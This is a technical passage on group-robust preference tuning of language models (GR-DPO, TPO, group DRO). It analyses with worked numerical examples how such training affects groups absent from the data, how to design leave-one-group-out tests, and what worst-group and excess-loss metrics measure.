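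For a fixed $q$, the loss is linear in $p$. At $q = 0.6$ it is $0.916 - 0.405p$, which falls as $p$ rises and equals 0.673 at $p = 0.6$. On this pair, any group with a rate between 60% and 90% is equivalent to a mixture of the two training groups (a 75% group to an even mixture, for example), so the bound of 0.673 applies to it. No mixture has a rate below 60%, and groups in that range have losses above the bound, such as 0.714 for a group at 50% and 0.916 for a group that never picks the first response. Groups above 90% also lie outside the ambiguity set, and their loss stays under 0.673 only because the line slopes downward.

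The line for pooled training is steeper, $1.386 - 1.099p$, and the two lines cross at a rate of about 68%. An absent group therefore has a lower loss under robust training if it picks the first response less than 68% of the time, and a higher loss otherwise. The data from the two training groups don't show which side of 68% a third group falls on.

The 20% group also gains less from robust training than the drop in its loss suggests. Both the pooled and robust policies favor the first response, which this group rejects four times out of five, so both order only 20% of its judgments correctly. Robust training gives the group a loss of 0.835, which is lower than under pooled training but still above the untuned reference model's 0.693.

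With more than one pair, the guarantee is narrower than this example suggests, because a mixture must use the same group weights on every pair. Suppose one training group picks the first response 90% of the time on one pair and 60% on another, and the other training group does the reverse. Robust training gives 75% on both pairs, and each training group has an average loss of 0.562. An absent group that picks the first response 60% of the time on both pairs has an average loss of 0.727. Its rate on each pair matches one training group's, but no single mixture of the two groups reproduces both rates. If the absent group also writes prompts that neither training group wrote, it is even further from any mixture.

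GR-DPO names the group in each prompt, so a flexible model could learn 90% for one training group and 60% for the other, and the worst loss would still be 0.673. An absent group's label never occurred in this training. Ramesh and colleagues allow the label to be either an index or a description in words. An index such as "group 3" carries no information about the group. A description such as "respondents from Brazil" may connect to what the model learned before preference tuning, but the guarantee does not cover the model's predictions for that group. If the model treated the new label like that of the 90% group, an absent group with a rate of 20% would have a loss of 1.863. Even an absent group with a rate of 65%, between those of the two training groups, would have a loss of 0.874.

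### Groups that are in the data but not in the objective

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a result about a related problem. In their setting, every group contributes training data, but the developers have not identified one of the groups and so leave it out of the robust objective. They assume that the population divides into at least two non-overlapping groups, each with a positive share, and that a best solution exists both for the average loss and for the worst-group loss. Ordinary training covers the whole population, including the omitted group. The proposition then states that there is at least one group whose omission has one of these consequences:

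- Ordinary training already gives an optimal solution to the robust objective over the remaining groups, so robust training cannot improve on it there.
- Some optimal solution to that robust objective has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

The proof starts from the fact that ordinary training has the lowest average loss. A model with different group losses must therefore do worse on at least one group. Suppose that the robust solution over all groups is such a model, and leave out a group on which it does worse than ordinary training. If the remaining groups can now reach a lower worst-case loss, they can do so only at the omitted group's expense, since otherwise the earlier solution would not have been optimal. If they cannot, the earlier solution is still optimal for them and still worse for the omitted group. (When ordinary training is itself the robust solution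 over all groups, the proof leaves out the group with the lowest loss.)

This is an existence result. As Gourabathina and colleagues point out, it does not mean that every omitted group suffers. It also gives no estimate of the harm, and it concerns some optimal solution, which may not be the one training finds.

The result does not carry over to a group that is absent from the data, as the example shows. If the 20% group's pairs are added to the training data without a group label, in the same number as each other group's, ordinary training settles on the average of the three rates, 57%, and the 20% group's loss is 0.783. Robust training over the two labeled groups still settles on 60%, which gives the 20% group a loss of 0.835. Ordinary training does better here only because it learns from the 20% group's judgments. When that group's data are missing altogether, robust training does better,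 with a loss of 0.835 for the group against 1.167 for ordinary training.

Gourabathina and colleagues demonstrated the harm with artificial data and simple linear classifiers. Two of the seven input features were related to the correct label in opposite directions in the known and unknown groups. Ordinary training used everyone's data, while group DRO gave the unknown group a weight of zero. In all 12 settings in their table, group DRO was less accurate than ordinary training on the unknown group, by 6 to 40 percentage points. The largest difference (85.1% against 44.8%) occurred with one known group and an unknown group 30% of its size. The researchers designed the groups to conflict, so these figures show how large the harm can be but don't estimate its usual size. The harm also tended to grow with the size of the unknown group, because ordinary training then had more of that group's data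 to learn from, an advantage it would not have if the group were held out.

### Wider ambiguity sets

Enlarging the ambiguity set can cover some populations that mixtures miss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes an earlier method by Krueger and others that allows negative group weights, as long as the weights still sum to one. This extends the line segment beyond its endpoints. In the example, a weight of 2 on the 60% group and −1 on the 90% group describes a population with a rate of 30%. The extension adds only populations that continue a difference already present between the training groups.

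A hierarchical ambiguity set allows group proportions to change and also allows each group's own distribution to move a limited distance, called a radius. Konti and colleagues allow for this movement because samples can be small and groups can change over time. Jo and colleagues make the radius inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in the group. Smaller groups therefore get a larger radius, because a small sample may represent its group poorly.

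The distributions in the set depend on how distance is measured. Under measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the set contains only reweighted versions of the existing data. Jo and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another, so the set can include examples that nobody collected. But these new examples must be close to old ones, and Jo and colleagues describe the flexible group proportions as adapting to new frequencies "without introducing entirely new groups". An absent group falls inside the set only if it closely enough resembles a training group or a mixture of training groups.

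### TPO's objective

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, applies a hierarchical ambiguity set to DPO. Its objective resembles that of GR-DPO:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\omega}\; \sum_g \omega_g\, \mathcal{R}_g(\theta) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \frac12 \sum_g \Big|\omega_g - \frac{N_g}{N}\Big| \le \rho_{\text{group}}$$

The group weights $\omega_g$ are again non-negative and sum to one, but they must also stay within a radius $\rho_{\text{group}}$ of the groups' shares of the training data. The term $\mathcal{R}_g$ replaces the group's ordinary DPO loss with its loss after unfavorable changes to its prompts and preferences.

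For the prompts, the algorithm shifts each prompt's embedding (the list of numbers by which the model represents the text) a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and leaves the responses as they are. For the preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the judgments on each pair could be reversed. Jian and Yang show that this second change turns the loss on a pair into

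$$-\log\sigma(M) + \rho\,\max(M, 0), \qquad M = \beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]$$

The added term penalizes confidence in the preferred response, so $M$ has a finite target, as in IPO. If $\rho$ is below one half, the loss is lowest at $M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the preferred response has probability $1-\rho$, or 95% for a radius of 0.05. If both within-group radii are zero, TPO reduces to group DRO with restricted weights.

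The two-group example shows the drawback of a wider set. With $\rho = 0.1$, a tenth of the 60% group's choices of the first response could be reversed, which would lower its rate to 54%. Robust training then fits a rate of 54%, and the bound on the loss becomes 0.690 for any group with a rate of at least 54%. With $\rho = 0.2$, the rate could fall to 48%. The set now includes populations on both sides of one half, so the best worst-case policy is a coin flip, with a loss of 0.693 for every group. A set wide enough to include the 20% group would therefore prevent the model from learning anything about this pair.

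### TPO's mixture-shift test

Jian and Yang built their benchmark from short English social-media texts labeled by emotion. They gave a model the first four tokens of each text, sampled eight continuations, and scored them with a reward weighted 20% on anger and 80% on fear. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations formed a preference pair. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to form the six clusters. The clusters' shares ranged from 40% down to 3% in training and were equal in the mixture-shift test.

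The table gives the accuracy on the worst cluster in this test, in percent. Jian and Yang tested the group-only variant, which turns off the changes to prompts and preferences, only on the two smaller models:

| Model | DPO | Group-only TPO | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.15 | 76.76 | 81.65 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.44 | 83.39 | 83.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.53 | not tested | 78.47 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 80.69 | not tested | 86.92 |

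The differences between DPO and the group-only variant, 0.61 and −0.05 points, are smaller than their standard deviations over three training runs (0.9 to 2.1 points). Chance differences between test sets may be larger still. The worst-cluster accuracy of full TPO on LLaMA-3.2-1B was 87.55% on the test set with the training proportions and 83.50% on the one with equal shares, even though changing the clusters' proportions cannot change a model's true accuracy within any cluster.

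The near-zero gain shows that reweighting these clusters with Jian and Yang's settings did not noticeably improve the worst one. It does not show that reweighting fails when groups disagree, because a single scoring rule generated the preferences in all six clusters. The settings were also unfavorable to group weighting. Jian and Yang selected them by average accuracy, not worst-cluster accuracy, and tried no group radius above 0.2. The equal-share population is about 0.32 from the training population by the formula above, so it lay outside the ambiguity set. Every cluster was present in training, so the result is not direct evidence about absent groups.

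Full TPO did better on three of the four models, by 4 to 6 points. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of the gain came from the changes to the prompts, which reached 80.43% on their own. Part of the gain could also come from tuning, since the search ranges for TPO allow up to 640 combinations of settings and the paper lists no comparable search for plain DPO.

Another test in the paper comes closer to an absent group. Jian and Yang kept the training proportions but reversed the scoring rule to 80% anger and 20% fear, so no training pair reflected the preferences in the test. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst-cluster accuracy was 78.16% with DPO and 82.34% with full TPO. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was nearly the same with both, at 81.42% with DPO and 81.31% with full TPO. But DPO's average accuracy on Qwen fell by only 4 points when the rule changed, which suggests that the two rules order most pairs the same way. Real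 groups may differ more than these two rules do, and may differ on particular topics.

### How robust training could still help

The best argument that robust training helps absent groups is that it makes the model cautious, and a cautious model loses less when it is wrong. On a single pair, with no information about who is asking, robust training never moves the model further from 50% than pooled training does. If every training group favors the same response, the model predicts the rate of the most divided group, and if the groups favor different responses, it predicts 50%. In the example, each 10-point drop in an absent group's rate adds 0.04 to the loss after robust training and 0.11 after pooled training.

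With several pairs, this holds only on average. Suppose two groups have rates of 90% and 50% on one pair, and 60% and 80% on another. Pooled training gives 70% on both pairs, while robust training gives about 63% on the first and 74% on the second. The robust model is more confident than the pooled model on the second pair, so an absent group with the opposite preference on that pair would be worse off there.

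Developers can also make a model more cautious without using groups. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, guard only against errors in the preference probabilities, and show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is largest when the model is confident about a pair on which judgments are split. At a radius of 0.01 in their formula, a 60% preference leads to a target of about 55%, and a 90% preference to a target of 87%. The method needs several judgments per pair or some other estimate of how divided people are. With one judgment per pair, it is identical to DPO unless developers first soften the labels, for example by treating each judgment as 95% certain. If GR-DPO lowers a held-out group's loss, comparing it with such a method would show whether the group weights were necessary.

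Caution alone also does little for accuracy. A model that lowers its confidence in a response from 75% to 60% still ranks that response first. To rank more of an absent group's pairs correctly, training has to move the model toward preferences that the absent group shares. Giving more weight to a group that pooled training neglects can do this if the absent group resembles it. For example, if pooled training ignores a small group that wants religious replies to questions about grief, giving that group more weight would also help an absent group with similar wishes.

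This argument requires the absent group to be more like the group that gains weight than like the average annotator, at least on the pairs where the two differ. The model must also be able to apply what it learned to a user whose group label is new or missing. Finally, the group that gains weight must have a high loss because the model serves it badly, not because its members disagree with each other, as members of the 60% group do in the two-group example.

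Some evidence for shared structure comes from classification. Gourabathina and colleagues tested group DRO on real datasets in which the developers knew only some of the relevant groups. On chest X-rays, they revealed the patients' race but not their gender, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of the two. Group DRO reached 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training, although average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%. In a test of classifying online comments as toxic or not, they revealed one identity category at a time and measured worst-group accuracy over all the categories. With the category "Black" revealed, group DRO raised this accuracy from 48.0% to 66.7%. Unlike in the result with artificial data, robustness over known groups came with large gains for a wider set of groups.

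However, these gains may not come from group weighting. A baseline that retrained the classifier with balanced classes, without group labels in training, reached 71.1% on the X-rays and 62.8% on the comments. Much of the gain could therefore come from correcting for a rare class, such as "toxic". Preference pairs have no such class, since every pair has one preferred and one rejected response. The unrevealed groups were also present in the training data, unlike a held-out group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that independent benchmarks of robust methods have often had mixed results, and that ordinary training has sometimes matched or beaten the robust methods.

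## How to hold out a group

Researchers cannot tell from the training data whether GR-DPO helps a group absent from it, so they have to run a leave-one-group-out test. The main difficulties are keeping the held-out group's data out of training and not mistaking a different kind of test for this one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the grouping before training anything. Assign every annotator to exactly one group, and check that the groups differ in their preferences.
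2. Remove one group's judgments from every stage of training, including supervised tuning, any reward model and the validation data.
3. Tune a model on the remaining groups with each method under comparison. Choose all settings without the removed group's data.
4. Test each tuned model once on the removed group's preference pairs.
5. Put the group back, remove the next one, and start again from the original model. Repeat this for every group.
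6. Report the result of every round (each round is called a fold), not only the average.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when training has several stages. In Ramesh and colleagues' five-country experiment, supervised tuning on each country's most popular answers came before IPO and GR-IPO. Holding out Japan would therefore require both dropping its preference pairs and rerunning the supervised stage without its data. Otherwise, the model would already have been trained on the most popular Japanese answers before preference tuning began.

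The last step matters because an average can hide a failure. If a method raises accuracy by 2 points on each of four held-out countries and lowers it by 8 on the fifth, its average effect is zero.

Rotation also adds a lot of computing time. With five groups, three training methods and five random seeds, the test requires 75 training runs. Ramesh and colleagues needed about 3 to 5 hours per seed for a small model on a machine with A100 chips, and at that rate 75 runs would take 225 to 375 hours.

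### What to compare

The accuracy of GR-DPO on a held-out group means little without other models to compare it with. Four are necessary:

- The untuned model shows whether preference tuning helped the absent group at all.
- Pooled DPO, trained on the same remaining groups, is the ordinary method that GR-DPO is supposed to improve on.
- Size-balanced DPO (the importance sampling described earlier) shows how much of any gain comes from correcting for group size alone.
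- A model trained with the group included shows how much the group loses by being absent.

Suppose the untuned model orders 55% of a held-out group's pairs correctly, pooled DPO 61%, size-balanced DPO 63%, and GR-DPO 64%. Suppose also that pooled DPO reaches 70% when the group is included in training. Tuning on other people's preferences then raised accuracy on this group's pairs by 6 points, and leaving the group out lowered it by 9. GR-DPO recovered 3 of those 9 points, but size balancing alone recovered 2, so the changing group weights account for only one point, which could easily be chance.

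The model that includes the group must not train on the pairs used to test it, so researchers have to split the group's pairs in two, add one part to that model's training data, and test every model on the other part. Adding a group also makes the training set larger, and more data of any kind might improve the model. To rule this out, researchers can remove an equal number of randomly chosen pairs from the other groups.

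### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a model will serve Egyptians. "Testing on Egypt" could mean any of these:

- New questions: the model trained on some of the Egyptian annotators' judgments, and the test uses their judgments on other prompts.
- New people from a known group: the model trained on some Egyptians, and the test uses others.
- A new group: the model trained on no Egyptians.
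- New proportions of known groups: Egyptians supplied 10% of the training data and make up 50% of the test population.

Only holding out a whole group is a leave-one-group-out test. It often tests on new people and new prompts too, since the group's members are all new and, in conversation datasets, usually bring their own prompts.

The test with new proportions adds the least information. If the groups themselves have not changed, the model's accuracy on each group stays the same, so the new average can be calculated without a new measurement. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on a group that makes up 90% of the population and 60% accuracy on the rest has an average accuracy of 78%. If the two groups become equal in size, the average falls to 70%.

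None of the main experiments with GR-DPO, MaxMin-RLHF and TPO tested a new group, as the table below shows. (In the five-country experiment, some test questions may also have occurred in training with another country's answer, unless the split kept every country's version of a question together.)

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) held out whole groups in *Group Preference Optimization*. Their method, GPO, trains a small separate network to predict how a group will answer a survey question, given some of the group's answers to other questions. The language model does not change. They trained the network on 40%, 60% or 80% of 22 US groups from OpinionQA, a dataset of opinion-poll answers, and tested it on the remaining groups. They did the same with 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. In a separate experiment, they held out individuals. They took 100 participants from each of 15 surveys, trained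 on 40% of these people and tested on the other 60%.

| Experiment | What the test data contained | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues, five countries | Other survey items from the same countries | New questions |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, Tulu2-7B | Other simulated users with the same instructions | New people from known groups |
| Jian and Yang, group shift | The same six clusters in equal shares | New proportions |
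| Zhao and colleagues, US groups and countries | Groups absent from training, with some of their answers given | New groups |
| Zhao and colleagues, individuals | Other survey participants, with some of their answers given | New people |

GPO draws the training groups with equal probability and minimizes the average loss, so it is closer to size-balanced training and is not a group-robust or max-min method. The table therefore contains no direct evidence about how those methods affect a group entirely absent from training.

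### What the model learns about the absent group at test time

Researchers can give the model no information about the held-out group, give it the group's name, or give it some of the group's answers. The result can depend heavily on this choice.

Giving no information is the strictest option, and it matches the common situation in which a chatbot has no information about who is writing. It fits pooled DPO without group labels but not GR-DPO, where every training prompt named a group, because a prompt without a name would differ from the training prompts for reasons unrelated to the group's preferences. One remedy is to omit the name from some training prompts. Similarly, *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) included demographic and personality details in only 90% of training examples, and even then only a random selection of them, so that the model learned to work with incomplete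 profiles.

If the prompt names the held-out group, that name will not have appeared in preference tuning. Ramesh and colleagues began each prompt with "Opinion of people in", followed by the country and the question. With Japan held out, a correct answer could come from what the model learned about other countries during tuning, or from what it learned about Japan during its original training on general text. Giving the untuned model the same prompt helps to separate the two. Replacing "Japan" with the wrong country, such as Nigeria, is also a useful check. If accuracy on Japanese preferences stays the same, the model is probably not using the name.

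Zhao and colleagues tested whether a description of the group helped GPO, which already had some of the group's answers. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 means that the predicted shares of answers match the group's exactly:

| Share of groups used in training | Answers only | Answers and description |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 |

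The description lowered the score in all three cases, though the difference in the middle row is smaller than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small network lacks the general knowledge to interpret the description of an unfamiliar group. The result may not carry over to GR-DPO, which tunes a language model that has more of that knowledge. But it shows that a model trained on a limited number of group descriptions can do worse when it receives a new one.

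The last option is to give the model some of the group's answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with 15 or 20 questions per group. The test then measures how well a model adapts to a new group from a small sample. This is useful if a developer could collect such a sample before release, but the group is no longer fully held out. For a fair comparison, every method must receive the same answers.

The answers given to the model must not reveal the ones it has to predict. PHORECAST contains the reactions of more than 1,000 US participants to 37 public health posters, including ratings of their emotions, concern and motivation on nine-point scales. A tuned Llama model predicted 31% of the ratings exactly when given only a participant's demographic details, and 78% when given only the participant's other reactions to the same poster. In the second case, its accuracy was above 99% for concern and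 for the emotions. People's ratings are rarely that predictable, so the prompts may have contained the answers the model was supposed to predict. Even without such an error, someone's fear of a poster reveals a lot about how much it worries them. A stricter test would supply answers on one topic and ask about another.

### When held-out people remain in other groups

Holding out a group does not always remove its members from the training data. The 22 OpinionQA groups come from dividing the same kind of survey sample separately by region, education, gender, ideology, income, party, race and religion. A Hindu woman in the Northeast counts toward at least three groups. If researchers drop the figures for women, her answers still contribute to the figures for Hindus and for the Northeast.

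For a large group, this can give away most of the answer. Suppose that half the respondents in the South are women, that 50% of Southerners chose some answer, and that 40% of men did. If Southern men answer like other men, the rate $w$ for Southern women follows from

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times w = 0.5$$

which gives $w = 60\%$. A network would not solve this equation explicitly, but the information is there for it to learn from. Small groups leak much less through large ones. If 1% of Southern respondents are Hindu, changing all their answers would move the figure for the South by at most one percentage point. They could make up a much larger share of Asian respondents, however, and influence that group's figures more. An average over held-out OpinionQA groups therefore combines groups that are nearly absent from training with groups that are largely present.

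Researchers can avoid this problem by removing people instead of group totals. To hold out women, they would delete every woman's responses and recalculate the figures for all the other groups, so the figures for Democrats would include only male Democrats. This requires individual responses, which the OpinionQA surveys have, since Zhao and colleagues used them in their experiment with individuals.

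Countries rarely overlap, because each respondent normally counts toward only one, but they can be similar. The 14 countries that Zhao and colleagues used include Australia and New Zealand, as well as the United States and Canada. Holding out New Zealand while training on Australia is a valid test of a new group, but probably an easy one. To test on a population with no close match in the training data, researchers should hold out both countries together.

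Combinations of characteristics raise a related difficulty. Qadri and colleagues tested their model on three groups that they describe as unseen, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two points of the participant's rating:

| Test group | Untuned Llama | Tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25–34 | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| Technology workers earning at least $100,000 | 51.0% | 72.7% |
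| Non-Christian men | 50.7% | 76.6% |

They do not specify whether other women, or other people aged 25–34, stayed in the training data. If they did, the model could have learned the effect of gender from older and younger women and the effect of age from men. For example, suppose a preference pair gets the following shares for the first response:

| | Aged 35 and over | Aged 25–34 |
|---|---|---|
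| Men | 30% | 45% |
| Women | 50% | held out |

If gender and age each change the reward gap by a fixed amount, the three known shares determine the fourth. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the known gaps are −0.85 for older men, −0.20 for younger men and 0 for older women. The gap for younger women is then $0 + (-0.20) - (-0.85) = 0.65$, or a share of 66%. Holding out younger women shows whether the model can combine effects it has already learned, and whether younger women differ from what that combination predicts. The test reveals little about a population whose characteristics are all new.

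The improvements in the PHORECAST table are also hard to interpret because the only comparison is with the untuned model. On the main test set, random guessing came within two points of the right rating 65.6% of the time, more often than the untuned model did on any of these three groups. The test sets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a good part of the gain probably comes from learning how people use the rating scale. A comparison with a model whose training data included women aged 25–34 would have shown whether leaving them out made the predictions worse.

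PHORECAST's main test is even further from a test on new groups. The posters in its test set were new, but 479 of the 521 participants (92%) had supplied training examples with other posters. Only 42 participants were absent from training.

### Choosing settings without the held-out group

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, the penalty coefficient $\beta$, the step size for the group weights or when to stop training. If the developer tries several values and keeps the one that works best on the held-out group, that group's preferences have influenced the model. The result then no longer shows what would happen to a group about which the developer has no data.

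In the earlier example with training groups at 90% and 60%, robust training helped a held-out group at 20% and harmed one at 95%. A developer who chose the compromise setting $\chi$ separately on each held-out group could report the better loss for both, 0.835 for the 20% group and 0.343 for the 95% group. No single value of $\chi$ achieves both losses, and without the held-out data the developer would not know which value to use. More test data would not help, because the problem is not caused by sampling error.

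Sampling error adds to the problem, especially when one method has more settings than another. Suppose two methods have a true accuracy of 60% at every setting, and the held-out group has 200 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors for different settings were independent, the best of 20 settings would score 66% on average, and the best of two would score 62%. The first method would seem 4 or 5 points better only because more of its settings were tried. The real gap would be smaller, because all settings use the same test pairs and their errors are correlated. Robust methods usually have more settings than plain DPO, so this error tends to favor them.

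The held-out group can also influence training through automatic rules that use validation data. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, tied GR-IPO's learning rate to the worst group's validation loss. If researchers held out Japan but accidentally left it in the validation data, it would quite likely have the highest loss because it would be the only country absent from training, and its data alone would then control the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues used a validation score to decide when to stop training GPO and the methods they compared it with, but they do not specify which groups' answers went into that score. If the test groups' answers were included, the reported scores on new groups are somewhat too high.

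The simplest safe choice is to use validation pairs from the training groups. Jian and Yang did this for their shift tests. Their validation data had the same cluster shares and scoring rule as the training data, so the changed test conditions did not affect the selection. The criterion still matters because, in the example with two training groups, pooled training has the lower average loss on those groups (0.562 against 0.612), but robust training has the lower worst-group loss. Researchers should therefore choose the criterion before they see any test results.

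Validation on known groups has a drawback of its own, which is that it rewards a close fit to those groups and does not check how a setting performs on an absent one. A nested test does. With five countries and Japan as the test group, it works like this:

1. Set Japan's data aside completely.
2. Hold out each of the other four countries in turn, train on the remaining three with every candidate setting, and record the result on the country held out.
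3. Choose the setting with the best results over these four rounds.
4. Train on all four countries with that setting, and test once on Japan.
5. Repeat the whole process with each of the other countries as the test group.

With ten candidate settings, the selection takes 100 runs for one method and one seed, plus five for the final models. Handling each test group separately would take 200 runs for the selection, but half would be duplicates, because a model trained without Japan and Egypt can help choose the setting when either country is the test group. The chosen setting may differ between test groups, so researchers should report it for each. If the choices vary widely, four countries are probably too few to identify a setting that works for absent groups in general.

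Even with a nested test, researchers can see a poor result for Japan, change the method and run everything again. After several rounds, they have adapted the method to all five countries. A group that nobody examines until the method is final protects against this, but researchers can use it only once.

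## What worst-group metrics measure

A leave-one-group-out test gives one result per group. Researchers often condense these results into a single figure for the worst-served group, but there are several ways to do this, and they can single out different groups even for the same model. The definitions below use four quantities for each group $g$:

- $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the model's average loss on the group's preference pairs.
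- $\mathcal{L}_g^*$ is the lowest loss any model could reach on those pairs.
- $A_g$ is the share of the pairs that the model orders as the group did, with $s(y_w) > s(y_l)$.
- $W_g$ is the share of prompts on which members of the group prefer the model's response to that of a fixed comparison model.

| Metric | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | $\max_g \mathcal{L}_g$ | How poorly does the model predict the choices of the group it predicts worst? |
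| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_g A_g$ | For the worst-served group, how often does the model rank the preferred response first? |
| Best-to-worst gap | $\max_g A_g - \min_g A_g$ | How unequally does the model serve the groups? |
| Worst-group win rate | $\min_g W_g$ | How often does the least satisfied group prefer what the model writes? |
| Excess loss | $\mathcal{L}_g - \mathcal{L}_g^*$ | How much of a group's loss could a better model remove? |

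A leave-one-group-out test with five countries uses five models, each trained without one country's data and tested on that country. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the five results, so it describes the training method and not any one model that a developer would release.

The gap is the easiest of these metrics to misread. If accuracy for the best-served group falls from 80% to 65% while the worst stays at 60%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, even though accuracy hasn't improved for any group. The gap also doesn't show which group is ahead. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, the untuned models matched men's opinions better than women's, but after DPO toward each group, the match was better for women.

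### Loss and excess loss

Suppose two groups judge the same pair of responses. Members of a divided group pick the first response 55% of the time, and the model predicts 55% for them. Members of a united group pick it 90% of the time, but the model predicts only 70%.

| | Divided group | United group |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.688 | 0.441 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.688 | 0.325 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 0.116 |
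| Accuracy | 55% | 90% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 55% | 90% |

The divided group has the higher loss, but no model could predict its choices better, so the united group has the higher excess loss. Accuracy is also lower for the divided group, but neither group has room for improvement by that measure, because predicting 70% instead of 90% for the united group doesn't change which response the model ranks higher.

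In this case, GR-DPO would give most of the weight to the divided group, which has nothing to gain. With equally large groups, a step size of 0.01 and unchanged losses, the divided group's weight would be about 140 times the united group's after 1,000 draws from each. The united group would have less than 1% of the weight, so the model would learn that group's preferences very slowly.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that this can happen with a simple guessing task. One population always produces the value 0.1, and a noisy one produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must choose a single guess for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error:

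| Guess | Loss, constant population | Loss, noisy population | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, which lowers the noisy population's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant one's by 0.21. There is some similar evidence from training. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that a regret-based method had lower excess loss than group DRO on celebrity photos when groups had different amounts of added noise, but slightly higher excess loss without added noise.

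Excess loss can also mislead. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, model A has losses of 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, model B has 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has slightly more than 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The lowest reachable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the largest excess losses are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and slightly more than 0.5 for C. Minimizing the largest excess loss therefore selects B, even though C is far better for the second group and barely worse for the first. This happens because the first group's benchmark is 0, which only A reaches, with a loss of 1 on the second group. Reporting both loss and excess loss is therefore safer.

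### Estimating the noise floor

The lowest possible loss, or noise floor, depends on how much the members of a group disagree. One judgment per pair cannot show this, but if several members judge the same pair, researchers can take the share $\hat p$ who chose the first response and compute

$$-\hat p\log\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

Averaging this over pairs gives an estimate of the group's floor that tends to be too low. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the standard approximation of the bias, which is $1/(2n)$ for two options and $n$ judgments per pair.

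The bias is large for small $n$. Three judgments from the united group all agree 73% of the time, which makes the estimated floor zero. The estimate averages 0.17, while the true floor is 0.325. For the divided group it averages 0.47, while the true floor is 0.688, so a perfectly modeled group would seem to have an excess loss of 0.22. Adding the approximate bias of 1/6 back to the estimate reduces that excess to 0.05. Squared error is easier to handle, because its floor is exactly half the probability that two members disagree. Two judgments per pair are enough to estimate that probability without bias, given enough pairs.

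Small panels also distort estimates of the ceiling on accuracy. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and uses the average share of raters in the majority, 74.1%, as a ceiling. But five raters choosing at random would average 69% by this formula, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. The true ceiling is probably lower than 74.1%.

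Inoshita found that the conclusion can depend on the choice of estimator. In GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each, estimates of the lowest possible error rate for sorting comments into seven categories ranged from 26% to 39%. Estimates of the share of a classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. After all corrections, the only defensible conclusion was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

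Two of the safeguards in that study would also suit preference data. The first is to estimate the floor from half of the annotators and score the model against the other half, so that the same accidental votes do not affect both. The second is to allow for careless mistakes, since disagreement between annotators comes from both real differences and errors.

Without repeated judgments, one can try to infer the noise from a model's own errors. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) learn a noise scale for each prompt this way to improve DPO, but they warn that it may reflect other kinds of model error. Using such an estimate as a noise floor would make a group that the model serves badly look like one whose members disagree.

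### The transfer baseline

Excess loss compares a model with a perfect model of the held-out group. In a leave-one-group-out test, however, the model learned from other groups, so another useful comparison is how well a perfect model of one group would predict another group's judgments. Calculating this transfer baseline requires no training, but both groups must have judged the same items.

In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) calculated how far a perfect model of one group's average ratings of arguments would miss another group's. In one dataset, experts, students and crowd workers had rated the overall quality of 304 debate arguments from 1 to 3. A perfect model of the experts' average ratings would miss the students' average by 0.69 points and the crowd workers' by 0.43. A perfect model of the students' average ratings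 would miss the crowd workers' average by 0.48. The experts' and crowd workers' ratings followed the same general trend, but the students' ratings had almost no relation to either group's.

Group differences account for only part of these errors. Three experts and ten crowd workers rated each argument. If individual ratings of an argument had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the two panels' averages would differ by about 0.3 even if the groups had identical views. Splitting one group's raters at random and comparing the halves would show how much of the error comes from this noise. Which groups appear furthest apart also depends on the measure. When Romberg and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings instead of averages, experts and crowd workers were the furthest apart, although their average ratings of overall quality were the closest.

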